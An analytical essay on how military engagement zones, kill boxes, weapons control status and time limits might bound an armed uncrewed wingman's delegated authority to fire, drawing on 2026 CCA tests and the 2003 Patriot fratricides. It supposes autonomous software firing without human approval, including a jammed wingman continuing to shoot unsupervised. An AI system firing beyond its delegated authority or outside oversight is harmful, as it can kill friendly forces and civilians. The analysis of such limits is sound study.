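# Engagement zones, kill boxes and time limits as bounds on an uncrewed aircraft's authority to fire

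## Uncrewed wingmen and the zones that organise air combat

An uncrewed wingman is an armed, partly autonomous jet that flies with crewed fighters and takes orders from their pilots or from other operators. The US Air Force calls these jets collaborative combat aircraft and has ordered two designs into production, Anduril's FQ-44 Fury and General Atomics' FQ-42 Vengeance. The test versions are designated YFQ-44A and YFQ-42A. These jets will mainly fight other aircraft, in airspace that commanders already divide into blocks. Each block, known generally as an airspace control measure, has coordinates, a floor and a ceiling, hours of operation and rules for its use. Some blocks only keep aircraft from colliding, while others determine which forces deal with an enemy aircraft or where a pilot may attack without first checking with anyone.

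The blocks already have boundaries and set times, so they suggest a way to limit an uncrewed aircraft's authority to fire. A commander could mark out a zone, set a time for it to expire, and let an uncrewed wingman fire inside it until then without asking a person about each shot. Permission given in advance under stated conditions is called delegated authority. The Air Force does not grant it to its uncrewed wingmen today. It is still worth working out whether a zone and a time limit could contain that authority, because the tests of 2026 have brought the aircraft close to the point where only the Air Force's own rule keeps a person in the decision to fire.

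### From an operator's order to a missile launch

On 15 July 2026 the Air Force announced that a YFQ-44A had fired an AIM-120, the standard American medium-range air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert. No American aircraft of this type had fired one before. According to Anduril vice president Mark Shushnar, quoted in *YFQ-44A Fury 'Fighter Drone' Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026), the aircraft first took off from Edwards Air Force Base. Anduril's Lattice software then took in a target track, a running estimate of where an object is and where it is heading. An operator ordered the aircraft to engage that target, and it fired.

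A person picked the target and gave the order, and the software did the rest. With an AIM-120, that means getting to a position from which the missile can reach the target, passing the missile the target's position and speed, checking that the conditions for launch hold, and releasing it. General Dale White, who oversees the Air Force's most important weapons programmes, said in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The same announcement states that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release a weapon stays exclusively with a human operator.

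The two statements are consistent only if deciding and executing are separate. On that reading, the operator decides that this target should be shot at and the software controls how and exactly when, which is already a small delegation. White did not list the parameters, but a designated target, a range and a time limit would be natural ones. Full delegation would loosen the designated target from "this track" to "any track that meets this description, in this block of sky, before this hour".

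The July test provides little evidence about anything beyond the chain of steps. An Air Force spokesperson said the missile was inert, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026), and the target was digital, so the aircraft had no real object to hit or misidentify. Turkey and Australia had gone further in December 2025. A Turkish Kizilelma launched two missiles, one at a physical target drone, and an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat brought down a jet-powered target with an AIM-120.

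Tests later that year gave the software a wider range of tasks. In early October the pilot of an F-22, a crewed fighter, directed a single YFQ-44A in flight. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the pilot gave high-level tactical directives, which the drone's autonomy software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in November Hivemind, software from the company Shield AI, flew several uncrewed wingmen in formation and ran tactics for air combat beyond visual range. The more general the order, the more of the engagement the software handles, and the F-22 pilot's orders were already quite general.

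The YFQ-42A took its first shot in November, also with an AIM-120 at a digital target. It was the first aircraft of its kind to fire from an internal weapons bay, according to D'Urso (2026) in *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*. The bay matters because a missile hung under a wing shows up on radar. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, expects these aircraft to fly at the leading edge of combat, where a small radar signature may decide whether they survive. An enemy will also try hardest there to cut them off from their controllers. The YFQ-42A spent about a month on the ground in the spring after one crashed in the California desert (Breaking Defense, 2026). The Air Force hopes to bring the first of these aircraft into service around the end of the decade and to own at least 500 by 2032.

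### Why a commander might delegate the shot

The radio link creates the strongest pressure to let an uncrewed aircraft fire without a person approving each shot. If a crewed fighter loses its communications, the pilot can carry on with the mission or fly home. An uncrewed aircraft typically depends on a near-continuous exchange of data for both its flight and its payload, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Airspace Control* (2014), so planners must specify beforehand what it should do if the enemy jams the link. Usually they have it return to base. This is safe for a surveillance drone, but it leaves a fighter without its escort. If a person must approve every shot, an enemy can stop the aircraft from firing by jamming the link.

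The strength of this argument depends on where the controller sits. A controller in a nearby F-22 has a shorter link than one at a ground station, and shorter links are generally harder to jam. But the attraction of an uncrewed wingman is that a commander can send it ahead, into places where a crewed jet should not go, and the link gets longer the farther ahead it flies.

The time a person has to decide depends on range. Two jets flying head-on at 300 metres a second each close 36 kilometres in a minute. If they start 100 kilometres apart, they meet in nearly three minutes, which is long enough for a person to look at a track, ask a question and decide. At 20 kilometres they meet in about half a minute, and a missile would cover the distance faster still. Speed is therefore a good reason to delegate the decision to fire in close fights and in defence against incoming missiles, but a rather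 weak one for the long-range shots rehearsed in the 2026 tests. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Airspace Control* (2024) warns that ground operators of visually aimed air defence weapons normally have only a short time to decide whether to engage, and that identifying an aircraft by eye is difficult and risky. Such short decision times make a machine's speed attractive, but they raise an equal concern that it will shoot the wrong aircraft.

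The pilot's attention is another constraint. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, the senior uniformed officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, told a conference on 1 December 2026 that a "massive cognitive load" was overwhelming operators, and that the service would "risk drowning people in the data" once it had connected everything. Trevithick (2026) reported the remarks in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, and added that it is not entirely clear outside the Air Force how many wingmen the service expects one person to direct. Past proposals range from three to eight. A pilot approving shots for eight other aircraft while flying a fighter would have very little time for each.

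General Cropsey asked for a simple interface, as intuitive as a phone's, for "the individual that's responsible for making lethal decisions", and did not conclude that software should take over the decision to fire. Good displays might be enough, but they might also reduce approval to a reflex, so that a person formally makes the decision while exercising little judgment. Delegating by zone is a bet that a commander with an hour to think, a map and a staff can decide better in advance than a pilot with four seconds and a touchscreen. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems would govern any such delegation.

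### How a zone comes into force

In an American or NATO operation, the joint force commander is responsible for the airspace of the whole theatre. The commander appoints an officer as airspace control authority, to organise the airspace, and an air defence commander to plan the defence against aircraft and missiles. An air component commander runs air operations. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expect one person normally to hold these last three posts because their functions overlap. The officer who approves a zone is therefore often the one whose aircraft will fight in it, though acting in a different role.

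The airspace control authority first writes an airspace control plan, a standing document that the joint force commander approves. The plan sets out which kinds of zone the force will use, how units request one, how aircraft identify themselves, and what to do when communications fail. Each day, army, navy, air and marine headquarters submit their zone requests by a set deadline. The authority's staff combine the requests, resolve conflicts between them, and refer any they cannot settle to the joint force commander. The resulting airspace control order gives each measure's dimensions, restrictions and times. The order typically covers 24 hours, according to the U.S. Air Force's 2025 doctrine advisory *Control Below the Coordinating Altitude*, and often covers the same period as the air tasking order, which assigns aircraft to missions.

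Staff draw the zones in each order before the day begins, using what they know then, but they can and do change the order mid-cycle. NATO also lets the airspace control authority empower an operations centre or a controlling unit to arrange changes directly with the aircraft concerned before the amended order is formally issued. A human pilot hears about such a change on the radio, but software acting on delegated authority would keep applying the old zone from the morning's order unless someone had built a channel for the new one.

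The order also leaves out much of what a shooter needs to know. The rules of engagement, which set out when, where and against whom force may be used, may appear in a companion document called the special instructions, along with the criteria for telling friend from enemy. Staffs publish the special instructions in baseline, weekly and daily versions. Anyone converting "you may fire in this zone" into something a computer can check would have to collect the rules and criteria from several documents on different timetables, some of them written in prose for aircrew.

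Controllers use the zones under either positive or procedural control. Under positive control, they follow every aircraft on radar, identify it, and stay in constant contact. Under procedural control, they rely on orders agreed beforehand. An aircraft keeps to its block of airspace and its hours, and everyone else keeps out or knows what to expect. Positive control carries the least risk but needs the most radars, links and people. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require positive control procedures to include a way of falling back to procedural control if the radars or links fail.

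That fallback is the closest existing precedent for delegation by zone. Armed forces already expect to rely partly on published volumes and times when communications fail, which is also when an uncrewed wingman would lose its human approver. The precedent is limited, because a crewed force that falls back on procedures still has someone in every cockpit who can see when a procedure has stopped making sense.

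The normal principles apply to uncrewed aircraft, and the order may need to include their blocks and activation times. But the Air Force's 2025 advisory ends with a list of unanswered questions about the crowded low-altitude airspace over ground troops. One is whether a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it dives on a target, counts as an aircraft or as something more like artillery. Another is who has the authority to prevent friendly fire when crewed aircraft, drones and artillery get in one another's way.

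### Responsibility, coordination and authority to attack

An engagement zone is usually something narrower than a licence to shoot, though people reading about zones for the first time tend to assume that it is such a licence. Much of the confusion about armed drones comes from treating three separate matters as one.

In a fighter engagement zone, fighters normally deal with air threats, and surface-to-air missile crews leave those threats to them. This prevents two units from shooting at the same intruder, or each from assuming that the other will. The arrangement establishes which unit is responsible for responding, but not whether a particular radar contact should be fired on.

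Permission to enter an area or fire into it without coordinating concerns the risk to other friendly forces. A pilot who wants to attack something on the ground normally has to check that no friendly troops, aircraft or shells are in the way. Commanders can do this check in advance for a whole area, such as a kill box, and then waive it for individual attacks there. The waiver means that friendly units have left the area or accepted the risk, but it does not make everything still there a target.

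Authority to attack a given target comes through the chain of operational command and the rules of engagement. The airspace control authority may approve, amend or refuse requests for airspace, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve the power to "approve, disapprove, or deny combat operations" to operational commanders. NATO kept the same rule in its 2024 edition and made the air defence commander responsible for setting weapons control procedures. So a valid zone in a valid order does not by itself authorise a shot. A commander who wanted an uncrewed wingman to fire on its own inside a zone would have to grant that authority separately and state which targets it covers.

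Weapons control status sets how freely air defence units may fire. Under "free", they may fire at anything not identified as friendly; under "tight", only at what they have identified as hostile; and under "hold", only in self-defence or on a specific order. Combat identification means establishing what a detected object is, reliably enough to decide whether to use a weapon against it.

Identification is difficult. In the main method, one aircraft sends a coded query and a friendly aircraft's transponder sends back a coded reply. NATO warns against relying on that reply alone and wants at least one other source to agree with it. When the alliance issued the 2024 edition, Denmark stated that it had not yet fitted Mode 5, the current standard for these exchanges, to all its air force and navy platforms and radars. An aircraft that doesn't reply may therefore be an enemy, or an ally with old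 or broken equipment.

Suppose an uncrewed wingman is patrolling a fighter engagement zone when an unidentified aircraft crosses the boundary and does not answer a query. Fighters are responsible for engagements in this zone, so the wingman is the right type of aircraft to respond, and no friendly missile crew will fire into the same airspace. If the weapons control status is "tight", the wingman may not shoot, because nobody has established that the aircraft is hostile. If the status is "free", it may shoot at the same aircraft in the same place at the same time, provided the rules of engagement allow it. A check of position and time alone would therefore give the wrong answer in one of the two cases.

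The right of self-defence further complicates the use of zones and time limits. U.S. Air Force doctrine treats this right as inherent in all rules of engagement and weapons control procedures, and the special instructions normally specify whether it extends to defending others. This is a sensible backstop for a crewed aircraft in any zone and at any time, but an uncrewed wingman has no crew to protect. If its software could fire without an operator's approval to defend itself or the F-22 it was escorting, no zone or expiry time would limit that authority. The Air Force's present rule excludes this because an operator decides every release. A scheme of delegated authority would have to specify whether the software could fire in self-defence or in defence of others.

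## Fighter, missile and joint engagement zones

An air defence commander can stop an enemy aircraft with fighters or with missiles launched from the ground or from ships. If both pursue the same aircraft without coordination, a missile crew may hit the friendly fighter. Commanders reduce that risk, along with the duplicated and missed shots already described, by dividing the airspace into weapon engagement zones. The Joint Chiefs of Staff publication *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017) defines such a zone as airspace of set dimensions in which responsibility for engaging air and missile threats normally rests with a particular weapon system. Commanders can change the zones as the fighting moves.

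A newer edition of that publication is dated 6 April 2023. The US Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* lists the changes the service made to its own doctrine to match. They are small, such as replacing "attaining" with "achieving" in the definition of combat identification. NATO kept the same family of zones in its current edition of March 2024. The basic scheme therefore looks stable, though some details of the 2017 text may have changed. The working procedures are also under revision. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air and Missile Defense* (2023), a manual shared by the American services, went out for worldwide review in October 2025.

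### Who engages where

Planners generally draw missile engagement zones first, based on the range of the batteries and the places they defend. The zones are layered. In a high-altitude missile engagement zone, responsibility lies with units that have the longest-range surface-to-air missiles, including those that intercept ballistic missiles above the atmosphere. In a low-altitude zone, it lies with units whose missiles cover low and medium altitudes. In a short-range air defence zone, which planners may put inside either of the larger zones, it lies with units that protect a particular spot with guns and small missiles. An aircraft can therefore pass from one unit's responsibility to another's just by climbing or diving.

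The Joint Chiefs of Staff want a missile engagement zone to be large enough for crews to destroy an attacking aircraft before it can launch its own missiles. They also expect the air defence plan, the airspace control order and the special instructions to specify which targets crews may engage in the zone and with which weapons. A naval group usually keeps a missile engagement zone around its most valuable ship, such as an aircraft carrier, and defines it by altitude, distance and bearing from that ship. The zone therefore moves with the ship, and an aircraft that relied on fixed coordinates would soon have it in the wrong place.

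Fighter engagement zones mainly support combat air patrols, in which fighters wait on station for intruders. The floor is normally the coordination level, an altitude that separates aeroplanes from the helicopters below. The ceiling depends on how high the patrolling fighters or the main enemy aircraft can fly. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2014 airspace publication, these fighter operations usually take place above and beyond the range of land- and sea-based missiles. If a fighter zone and a missile zone cover the same ground, planners can stack one above the other.

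A joint engagement zone opens the same airspace to both fighters and missiles. Commanders can still divide the work, for example by assigning enemy aircraft to the fighters and enemy missiles to the batteries. They may accept the added danger to their own pilots because the enemy is sending in low-flying cruise missiles that every available weapon has to try to stop, or because there are far more places to defend than units to defend them.

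The Joint Chiefs of Staff consider a joint engagement zone appropriate only when commanders have high confidence in their shared picture of the air battle and positive control keeps surface-to-air missiles from targeting friendly fighters. Without positive control, every weapon system in the zone must be able to tell enemy, neutral and friendly aircraft apart. If any cannot, commanders should return to separate fighter and missile zones.

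When friendly fighters stay out of a missile crew's zone, the crew is less likely to hit one by mistake, even if its equipment for telling friend from foe is weak. A joint zone removes this protection, so the crew has to identify targets well. Likewise, the more kinds of friendly forces share an uncrewed wingman's zone, the less the zone protects them if the wingman misidentifies a target.

### Location as evidence of identity

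The rules of engagement and identification criteria described earlier still apply inside these zones, and being in one does not make an aircraft hostile. A fighter engagement zone may contain tankers, transports, damaged bombers returning home and perhaps an airliner that has strayed off its route.

The weapons free zone comes closest to an area where every aircraft is a target. NATO defines it as an air defence zone around key assets other than airbases, in which crews may fire at any target they have not positively identified as friendly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe weapons free zones around important government facilities, with tighter rules in the surrounding areas. This suits a small area around something valuable, where letting an attacker through could do more harm than shooting down the wrong aircraft, and where planners can warn everyone else to stay away. Those reasons weaken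 quickly if a commander applies the same rule to a large fighter zone over a front line.

An aircraft's location counts as evidence of its identity. American doctrine distinguishes positive identification, based on evidence such as coded replies, visual recognition or the physical characteristics of a radar return, from procedural identification, based on whether an aircraft keeps to the published routes, heights and times. Crews presume an aircraft following these rules is friendly. If it breaks them and nobody has positively identified it, they may presume it is hostile. Naval forces use distance in a similar way. NATO's identification safety range is the closest an aircraft may come to a group of ships before someone positively identifies it as friendly.

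The presumption can be wrong in both directions. A pilot with a failing engine may cut across a forbidden area, and an enemy may follow a friendly route. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that procedural identification carries a higher risk of friendly fire and leave the commander to decide when to take that risk. For example, in a mass raid by aircraft and cruise missiles that may be carrying weapons of mass destruction, a commander might accept weaker identification to keep even one attacker from getting through. The decision depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be on that day. A commander could write it into an uncrewed wingman's instructions in advance, but the wingman would keep applying it after the raid ended unless someone withdrew it.

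Crews also use formation assessment, assigning one aircraft's identity to others that fly close by and appear to support it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this "guilt by association" and warn that it can expose friendly aircraft to attack or protect hostile ones. An uncrewed wingman flying close to an F-22 may be identified as friendly because the F-22 is, but it would lose that protection when sent far ahead. If the wingman's own software used formation assessment, it could mistake a friendly jet chasing an enemy at close range for the enemy's partner.

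### Authority to identify, commit and engage

American air defence splits the decision to shoot into three authorities, and different people may hold them.

Identification authority is the power to classify an unknown contact, for example as friendly, neutral or hostile. The joint force commander normally delegates it to the air defence commander, who may pass it to regional and sector commanders and to tactical units, provided they can identify contacts in real time. Commit authority is the power to order a unit to prepare to engage, for example by sending a fighter to intercept or telling a battery to track a target. It does not include permission to fire. Engagement authority is the power to decide that a unit will use its weapons against a particular threat.

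The Joint Chiefs of Staff state that the decision to engage remains separate from the decision to commit, even when one unit holds both authorities. A joint force commander may let sector commanders send fighters to intercept but keep the decision to fire at a higher level, so that a junior commander does not escalate the conflict by accident. Pilots and controllers also mark the difference on the radio, and ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air Control Communication* (2024) covers the calls for committing, declaring and shooting under separate headings.

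The level at which engagement authority is held also depends on the target. In an example from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, short-range air defence units may decide for themselves to fire at cruise missiles and drones, and surface-to-air missile units may do so against ballistic missiles. For enemy aircraft, the decision normally stays with the sector commander or someone higher. This makes sense because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to respond and has nobody on board, whereas a radar contact that looks like an enemy aircraft may turn out to be a friendly jet or an airliner.

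This gives a commander more choices than allowing or forbidding an uncrewed wingman to fire. Its software could hold only commit authority and manoeuvre into a firing position while it waited for a person to approve the shot. That would save time at little legal risk, though an enemy pilot who saw the jet closing in might well shoot first. Or a commander could delegate engagement authority only against cruise missiles and drones, which would be close to what short-range air defence crews may already do. Letting software shoot down crewed aircraft would go much further, because doctrine normally reserves that decision for levels above the individual human crew.

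In the July 2026 test, the operator's single order seems to have both committed the YFQ-44A and authorised the shot. In combat, the pilot of a nearby F-22 might commit several wingmen at once and decide on each shot separately.

Surface-based air defence units work under three modes of control. Under centralised control, which is normal against aircraft, a unit must ask a higher headquarters for permission to engage each track. Under decentralised control, the headquarters monitors the unit and steps in only when necessary, such as to protect a friendly aircraft or stop two units from firing at the same target. The third mode, autonomous operations, begins when a unit has lost all contact with its headquarters. "Autonomous" here refers to this loss of contact, not to software. The unit's commander "assumes full responsibility for control of weapons" and continues under the existing rules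 of engagement, weapons control status and earlier orders.

An uncrewed wingman whose communications were jammed would be in much the same position as a missile battery cut off from its commanders, which doctrine permits to go on firing. Crewed fighters have some of the same freedom, since they may intercept on their own when authorised or when they are too far forward for a controller to direct them. The Air Force wants to send its uncrewed wingmen that far forward. But with both the battery and the crewed fighter, a person at the weapon takes over the responsibility. If a jammed wingman kept firing, the responsibility would have to stay with the commander who had delegated the authority, and that commander would not know what the wingman was shooting at.

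### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing all three people aboard. The Patriot is a surface-to-air missile system that can identify and engage both aircraft and ballistic missiles largely automatically.

On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado GR4 returning to its base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The symbol on the battery crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. The crew sent an identification query, received no reply, and had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. The board criticised the Patriot software's criteria for recognising anti-radiation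 missiles as too broad for the threat that Iraq posed.

The board also found that the crew's isolation had contributed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through another battery and lacked the wider air picture. The board thought that with that picture the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even with a silent transponder. Routes and zones help a crew identify a contact only if it can compare the contact with the traffic that should be there, and this crew had little information except the behaviour of a single track.

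On 2 April Patriot operators near Karbala shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. US Central Command's investigation concluded that they had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi ballistic missile. Between the two shootings, after a warning that a radar had locked on to the aircraft, the pilot of an American F-16 fired at the source, which turned out to be a Patriot radar. Nobody was hurt.

In both fatal cases, classifying the aircraft as a missile removed the safeguards that normally protect aircraft. Zones and weapons control status restrict fire at aircraft, but crews have much more freedom against incoming missiles. Under the 2017 doctrine, any unit directly threatened by a missile may still normally engage it, whether the status is "free" or "tight". A system that mistakes a fighter for a missile therefore moves it from the target category with the most human supervision to one with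 very little. If a commander gave an uncrewed wingman authority to fire only at cruise missiles, as suggested above, the safety of this arrangement would depend largely on how well the wingman's software distinguished a cruise missile from a low, fast jet.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance and published a summary in January 2005. It reported that the equipment for querying friendly aircraft had performed poorly and that the batteries and other air defence units did not share an adequate picture of the airspace. It also found that the Patriot ran largely automatically and that the Army trained its operators to trust the software, and it recommended more operator involvement and control. These crews were present, awake and formally in charge, so putting a person in the sequence does not guarantee an independent check. The cases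 are weaker evidence against delegation itself. They mostly show the danger when identification fails and the firing unit is cut off from people who know more.

### An uncrewed wingman inside and between zones

Neither American nor NATO doctrine settles whether an uncrewed wingman counts as a fighter in a fighter engagement zone. The Joint Chiefs of Staff mention uncrewed aircraft in their definition of the zone, but as threats that fighters may have to engage. The Air Force's designation FQ-44 suggests that a wingman does count, since the "F" stands for fighter and the "Q" for uncrewed. The normal principles of airspace control do not resolve the question, because they cover where uncrewed aircraft may fly but not who is responsible for an intruder.

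A commander could settle whether an uncrewed wingman counts as a fighter with a line in the special instructions. But fighters in a fighter engagement zone are normally in contact with a controller, who points out targets, helps to identify them when possible and may send the fighters elsewhere. If an uncrewed wingman took over a fighter's responsibility for part of the zone and then lost its link, the Air Force's present rule would no longer let it fire. Other units might still leave intruders to it, which would create a gap in the defence. The order would have to name a crewed fighter or a battery to take over if the link failed.

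A joint engagement zone is harder still because it depends on positive control and a reliable shared picture, and a jammed wingman has lost its own access to both. Controllers might still see it on radar and keep friendly missiles away from it, so it might be fairly safe. The greater danger is to other friendly aircraft if it keeps firing based on its own sensors alone. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow commanders to accept a higher risk of friendly artillery hitting uncrewed aircraft than crewed ones. A commander might likewise accept more risk to uncrewed wingmen in a joint zone, because losing one costs money and not a pilot. That reasoning doesn't justify the risk to crewed jets that the wingman might hit, so a cautious commander would suspend its authority to fire in a joint zone as soon as its link failed.

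Suppose a wingman in a fighter zone is chasing an intruder that is flying at 300 metres a second towards a missile zone 15 kilometres away. The intruder will cross the boundary in 50 seconds. If the wingman follows, it will enter airspace where a missile crew has responsibility and may be about to fire.

NATO naval forces use a crossover zone, which is airspace next to a missile engagement zone. Fighters may enter the crossover zone in hot pursuit to complete an interception. The pilot has to count down the seconds until the engagement so that others know how long the fighter will need. The US Marine Corps also uses a crossover zone, but as an overlap between its fighter and missile zones where controllers choose the better weapon for each target. Software could probably calculate the NATO countdown more accurately than a pilot in a tight turn. But the countdown is useful only if the missile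 crew hears it, so an uncrewed wingman with a jammed link could not use this procedure.

The authority to fire may also change at the boundary. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe boundaries between sectors and units as areas of risk, and want forces to rehearse firing across them as well as plan it. If an engagement crosses a unit boundary, the unit under threat normally gets priority to fire. When one headquarters temporarily hands engagement authority to another, both headquarters and the units under them should acknowledge the transfer. Weapons control status may also differ from one area of airspace to another, or between weapons in the same airspace. American forces generally announce the status by voice and text chat, not over the tactical data links that carry tracks between aircraft. An uncrewed wingman would therefore need a separate channel for the status, as it would for changes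 to the zone itself.

A workable rule would end the wingman's delegated authority at the boundary of its zone, unless a controller on the other side had accepted the pursuit and confirmed the status there. With no link, the wingman would turn back. Enemy pilots might learn to flee across the boundary, but across this one they would meet a missile battery responsible for shooting at them. The rule works less well where a fighter zone borders undefended airspace, because an intruder could escape by crossing. To prevent that, a commander would have to extend the zone beforehand or send a crewed fighter after the intruder.

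## Kill boxes

Kill boxes organise attacks on ground targets, whereas engagement zones divide up the work of shooting at aircraft. Kill boxes are closer than engagement zones to the permission a commander would have to give an armed uncrewed aircraft, because a crew inside a kill box may attack without first asking the headquarters in charge of the area.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Fire Support* (2019) defines a kill box as a three-dimensional measure that staffs normally build from two parts. The first, a fire support coordination measure, covers an area of ground. Such measures are lines or areas on a map that show where units may shoot and whom they must consult first. The second, an airspace control measure, covers the air above. Inside the box, aircraft may attack surface targets without further coordination with the commander who set it up and without terminal attack control,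 in which a specially trained controller directs each attack and clears each weapon release.

Opening a kill box does not order anyone to attack. The Joint Chiefs call it "a measure, not a mission". Commanders use kill boxes for interdiction, which is attacking enemy forces and supplies before they reach the fighting, but not for close air support, where friendly troops are so near the target that someone has to supervise each strike.

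### From a map grid to a permission

Planners in South Korea and West Germany drew the first kill boxes in the late 1970s, according to *Kill Box Update 2022* (Fillman and DeFore, 2022). They wanted a grid that would let them quickly coordinate bombers, fighters, attack helicopters and artillery over the same ground.

In the 1991 Gulf War, air planners used kill boxes measuring 30 minutes of latitude by 30 minutes of longitude, about 56 kilometres from north to south and somewhat less from east to west. *Kill Box Update* (Neuenswander, Bielinski and Smith, 2008) describes how aircraft hunted Iraqi ground forces in these boxes beyond the fire support coordination line. Short of that line, air strikes need the ground commander's approval. Pilots known as killer scouts pointed out targets in an assigned box and kept incoming aircraft out of one another's way. Planners used the boxes mainly to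 keep aircraft apart, but also as a convenient way to send aircraft from one place to another.

The same squares were used in Kosovo and in the first months of the war in Afghanistan. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the American air headquarters for the region wrote a new procedure that called every square in the theatre a kill box, whether or not anyone was meant to attack there. It also divided each square into nine "keypads" of ten nautical miles a side. When a box was "open", the land forces kept their artillery fire below an agreed altitude and aircraft could attack. A box that was not open could be used for any purpose, so a controller might send a jet to one to refuel.

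By 2003, calling an area a kill box no longer meant that aircraft had permission to attack there. Fillman and DeFore note that the boxes used that year implied no prior coordination and did not appear on the airspace control order, so crews had to find out by other means whether a box was open. Pilots could ask, but software that took "kill box" to mean "aircraft may attack here" would have treated all of Iraq as open to attack.

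Officers who reviewed the campaign wanted to reserve the term "kill box" for places where aircraft were meant to attack, and to use a separate grid for navigation. They also discussed whether the term was too barbaric for the Department of Defense, but kept it. Their first multi-service manual, published in June 2005, made the kill box a fire support coordination measure, so opening one became a way for ground and air commanders to coordinate their fire. The manual also stopped tying boxes to the grid. Staffs would still normally use grid squares as boundaries, but a box could follow a river or form a circle around a point.

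A Pentagon test programme then tried to improve on the manual with a "joint fires area" that had no colour-coded types. The idea depended on software that was not ready, so the services borrowed its best practices but kept their kill boxes. American forces in Korea adopted their own version, with stacked areas in which each colour stood for a band of altitude, so the colours had different meanings in Korea than everywhere else.

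Meanwhile, the software that produced the daily airspace order still used a message format from 2004, which reflected the doctrine of 2003. The agency in charge of the format created a code for the new kind of box, KILLBX, but put it in a later version that the software never adopted. As a result, for some sixteen years the American military had a formal definition of a kill box that its airspace order could not transmit under that name. Staffs improvised. The 2014 and 2018 editions of the manual gave instructions that the fielded systems often could not carry out, and its writers did not discover this until 2020. In December 2021, a test on the services' actual systems established how to build a kill box from parts of the old format.

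The current edition is the Air Land Sea Application Center's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Planning and Employment* (2022). Its distribution is restricted, so outsiders cannot check the procedures now in force, but Fillman and DeFore announced the two main changes in advance: a kill box should appear on the airspace control order or an update to it, and staffs should construct it there in one standard way. The details of that method are not public.

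### Blue boxes, purple boxes and who opens them

The best public account of the mechanics is in the U.S. Army's *Fire Support* (2011), which the Army has since replaced. A blue kill box is for attacks from the air. It typically runs from the ground up to a maximum altitude, and artillery does not normally fire into or through it. A purple kill box lets aircraft and artillery attack in the same period by separating them in height. For example, aircraft might have to stay above 15,000 feet while gunners choose trajectories that peak at 14,000 feet. Neither then has to call the other before firing, but pilots cannot descend for a closer look at a doubtful target.

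The commander whose operation the attacks support opens the box, with authority from the joint force commander and after consulting neighbouring and affected units. Over land, this is usually the senior army or marine headquarters responsible for that ground. Staff then label the box with its colour, the name of the headquarters, its altitudes, and its start and end times. They may write "on order" instead of the times, which means the headquarters will announce them later. Staff may not use the name of a box twice, which would help both pilots and computers tell boxes apart.

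A box closes at its published end time, or earlier if the commander withdraws it, and the closure is announced by voice and data link. The 2021 test confirmed that people at every level of headquarters still have to track by hand whether each box is open and what is firing into it. In the first days of past large wars, staffs may have updated the airspace order as often as twelve times a day. At that rate, boxes loaded before take-off could be out of date before an uncrewed aircraft arrived, so whether they are still safe to act on depends partly on the length of the mission.

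A box can also contain smaller areas with tighter rules that override its own. Inside a no-fire area, nobody may shoot unless the headquarters that drew it approves the particular mission, or an enemy there attacks a friendly force that needs immediate protection. In the second case, the force may respond only with the minimum it needs. Commanders can use a no-fire area to protect a hospital or a friendly patrol in an otherwise open box.

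Someone has to draw the kill box, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff require staffs to review the no-strike list, which names protected places, and turn it into measures on the map. They warn that failing to do so may kill or injure civilians. If the staff miss a clinic, a pilot might still notice the red cross on its roof, but software that relied on the map would treat the clinic as unprotected.

### The grid behind the boxes

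Since 2009 the manual has based kill boxes on the Global Area Reference System, which the Secretary of Defense made a standard in 2006. The system divides the world into cells of 30 minutes of latitude by 30 minutes of longitude. Each cell's label has a number that increases eastwards from the 180th meridian and a pair of letters that advances northwards from the South Pole.

A diagram from the American mapping agency NGA uses the label 006AG39. The 006 is the sixth strip of longitude and AG is the seventh strip of latitude, and they cross at one cell in Antarctica. The 3 marks the south-western quarter of that cell, and the 9 marks the south-eastern ninth of that quarter, an area now known as a keypad.

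| Unit | Example label | North to south | East to west at the equator | East to west at 30° north | East to west at 60° north |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell (30 minutes) | 006AG | 56 km | 56 km | 48 km | 28 km |
| Quadrant (15 minutes) | 006AG3 | 28 km | 28 km | 24 km | 14 km |
| Keypad (5 minutes) | 006AG39 | 9 km | 9 km | 8 km | 5 km |

The cells narrow towards the poles because the meridians converge. The Civil Air Patrol's *Global Area Reference System* gives the area of a full cell as about 900 square nautical miles (3,100 square kilometres) at the equator. At the latitude of Kuwait, a cell covers about 2,700 square kilometres. In Iraq in 2003, "keypad" meant a square ten nautical miles across, roughly four times the area of a keypad today.

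The system appeals to aircrew mainly because a short label is quick to say over a bad radio and hard to garble. It also suits software, which needs only four comparisons to check whether a position lies inside a cell. But even the smallest cell, a keypad, covers about 75 square kilometres at the latitude of Kuwait, more than the land area of Manhattan. It could hold a tank battalion along with a town and the road its people use to leave, so a position inside a cell is not enough to identify a target.

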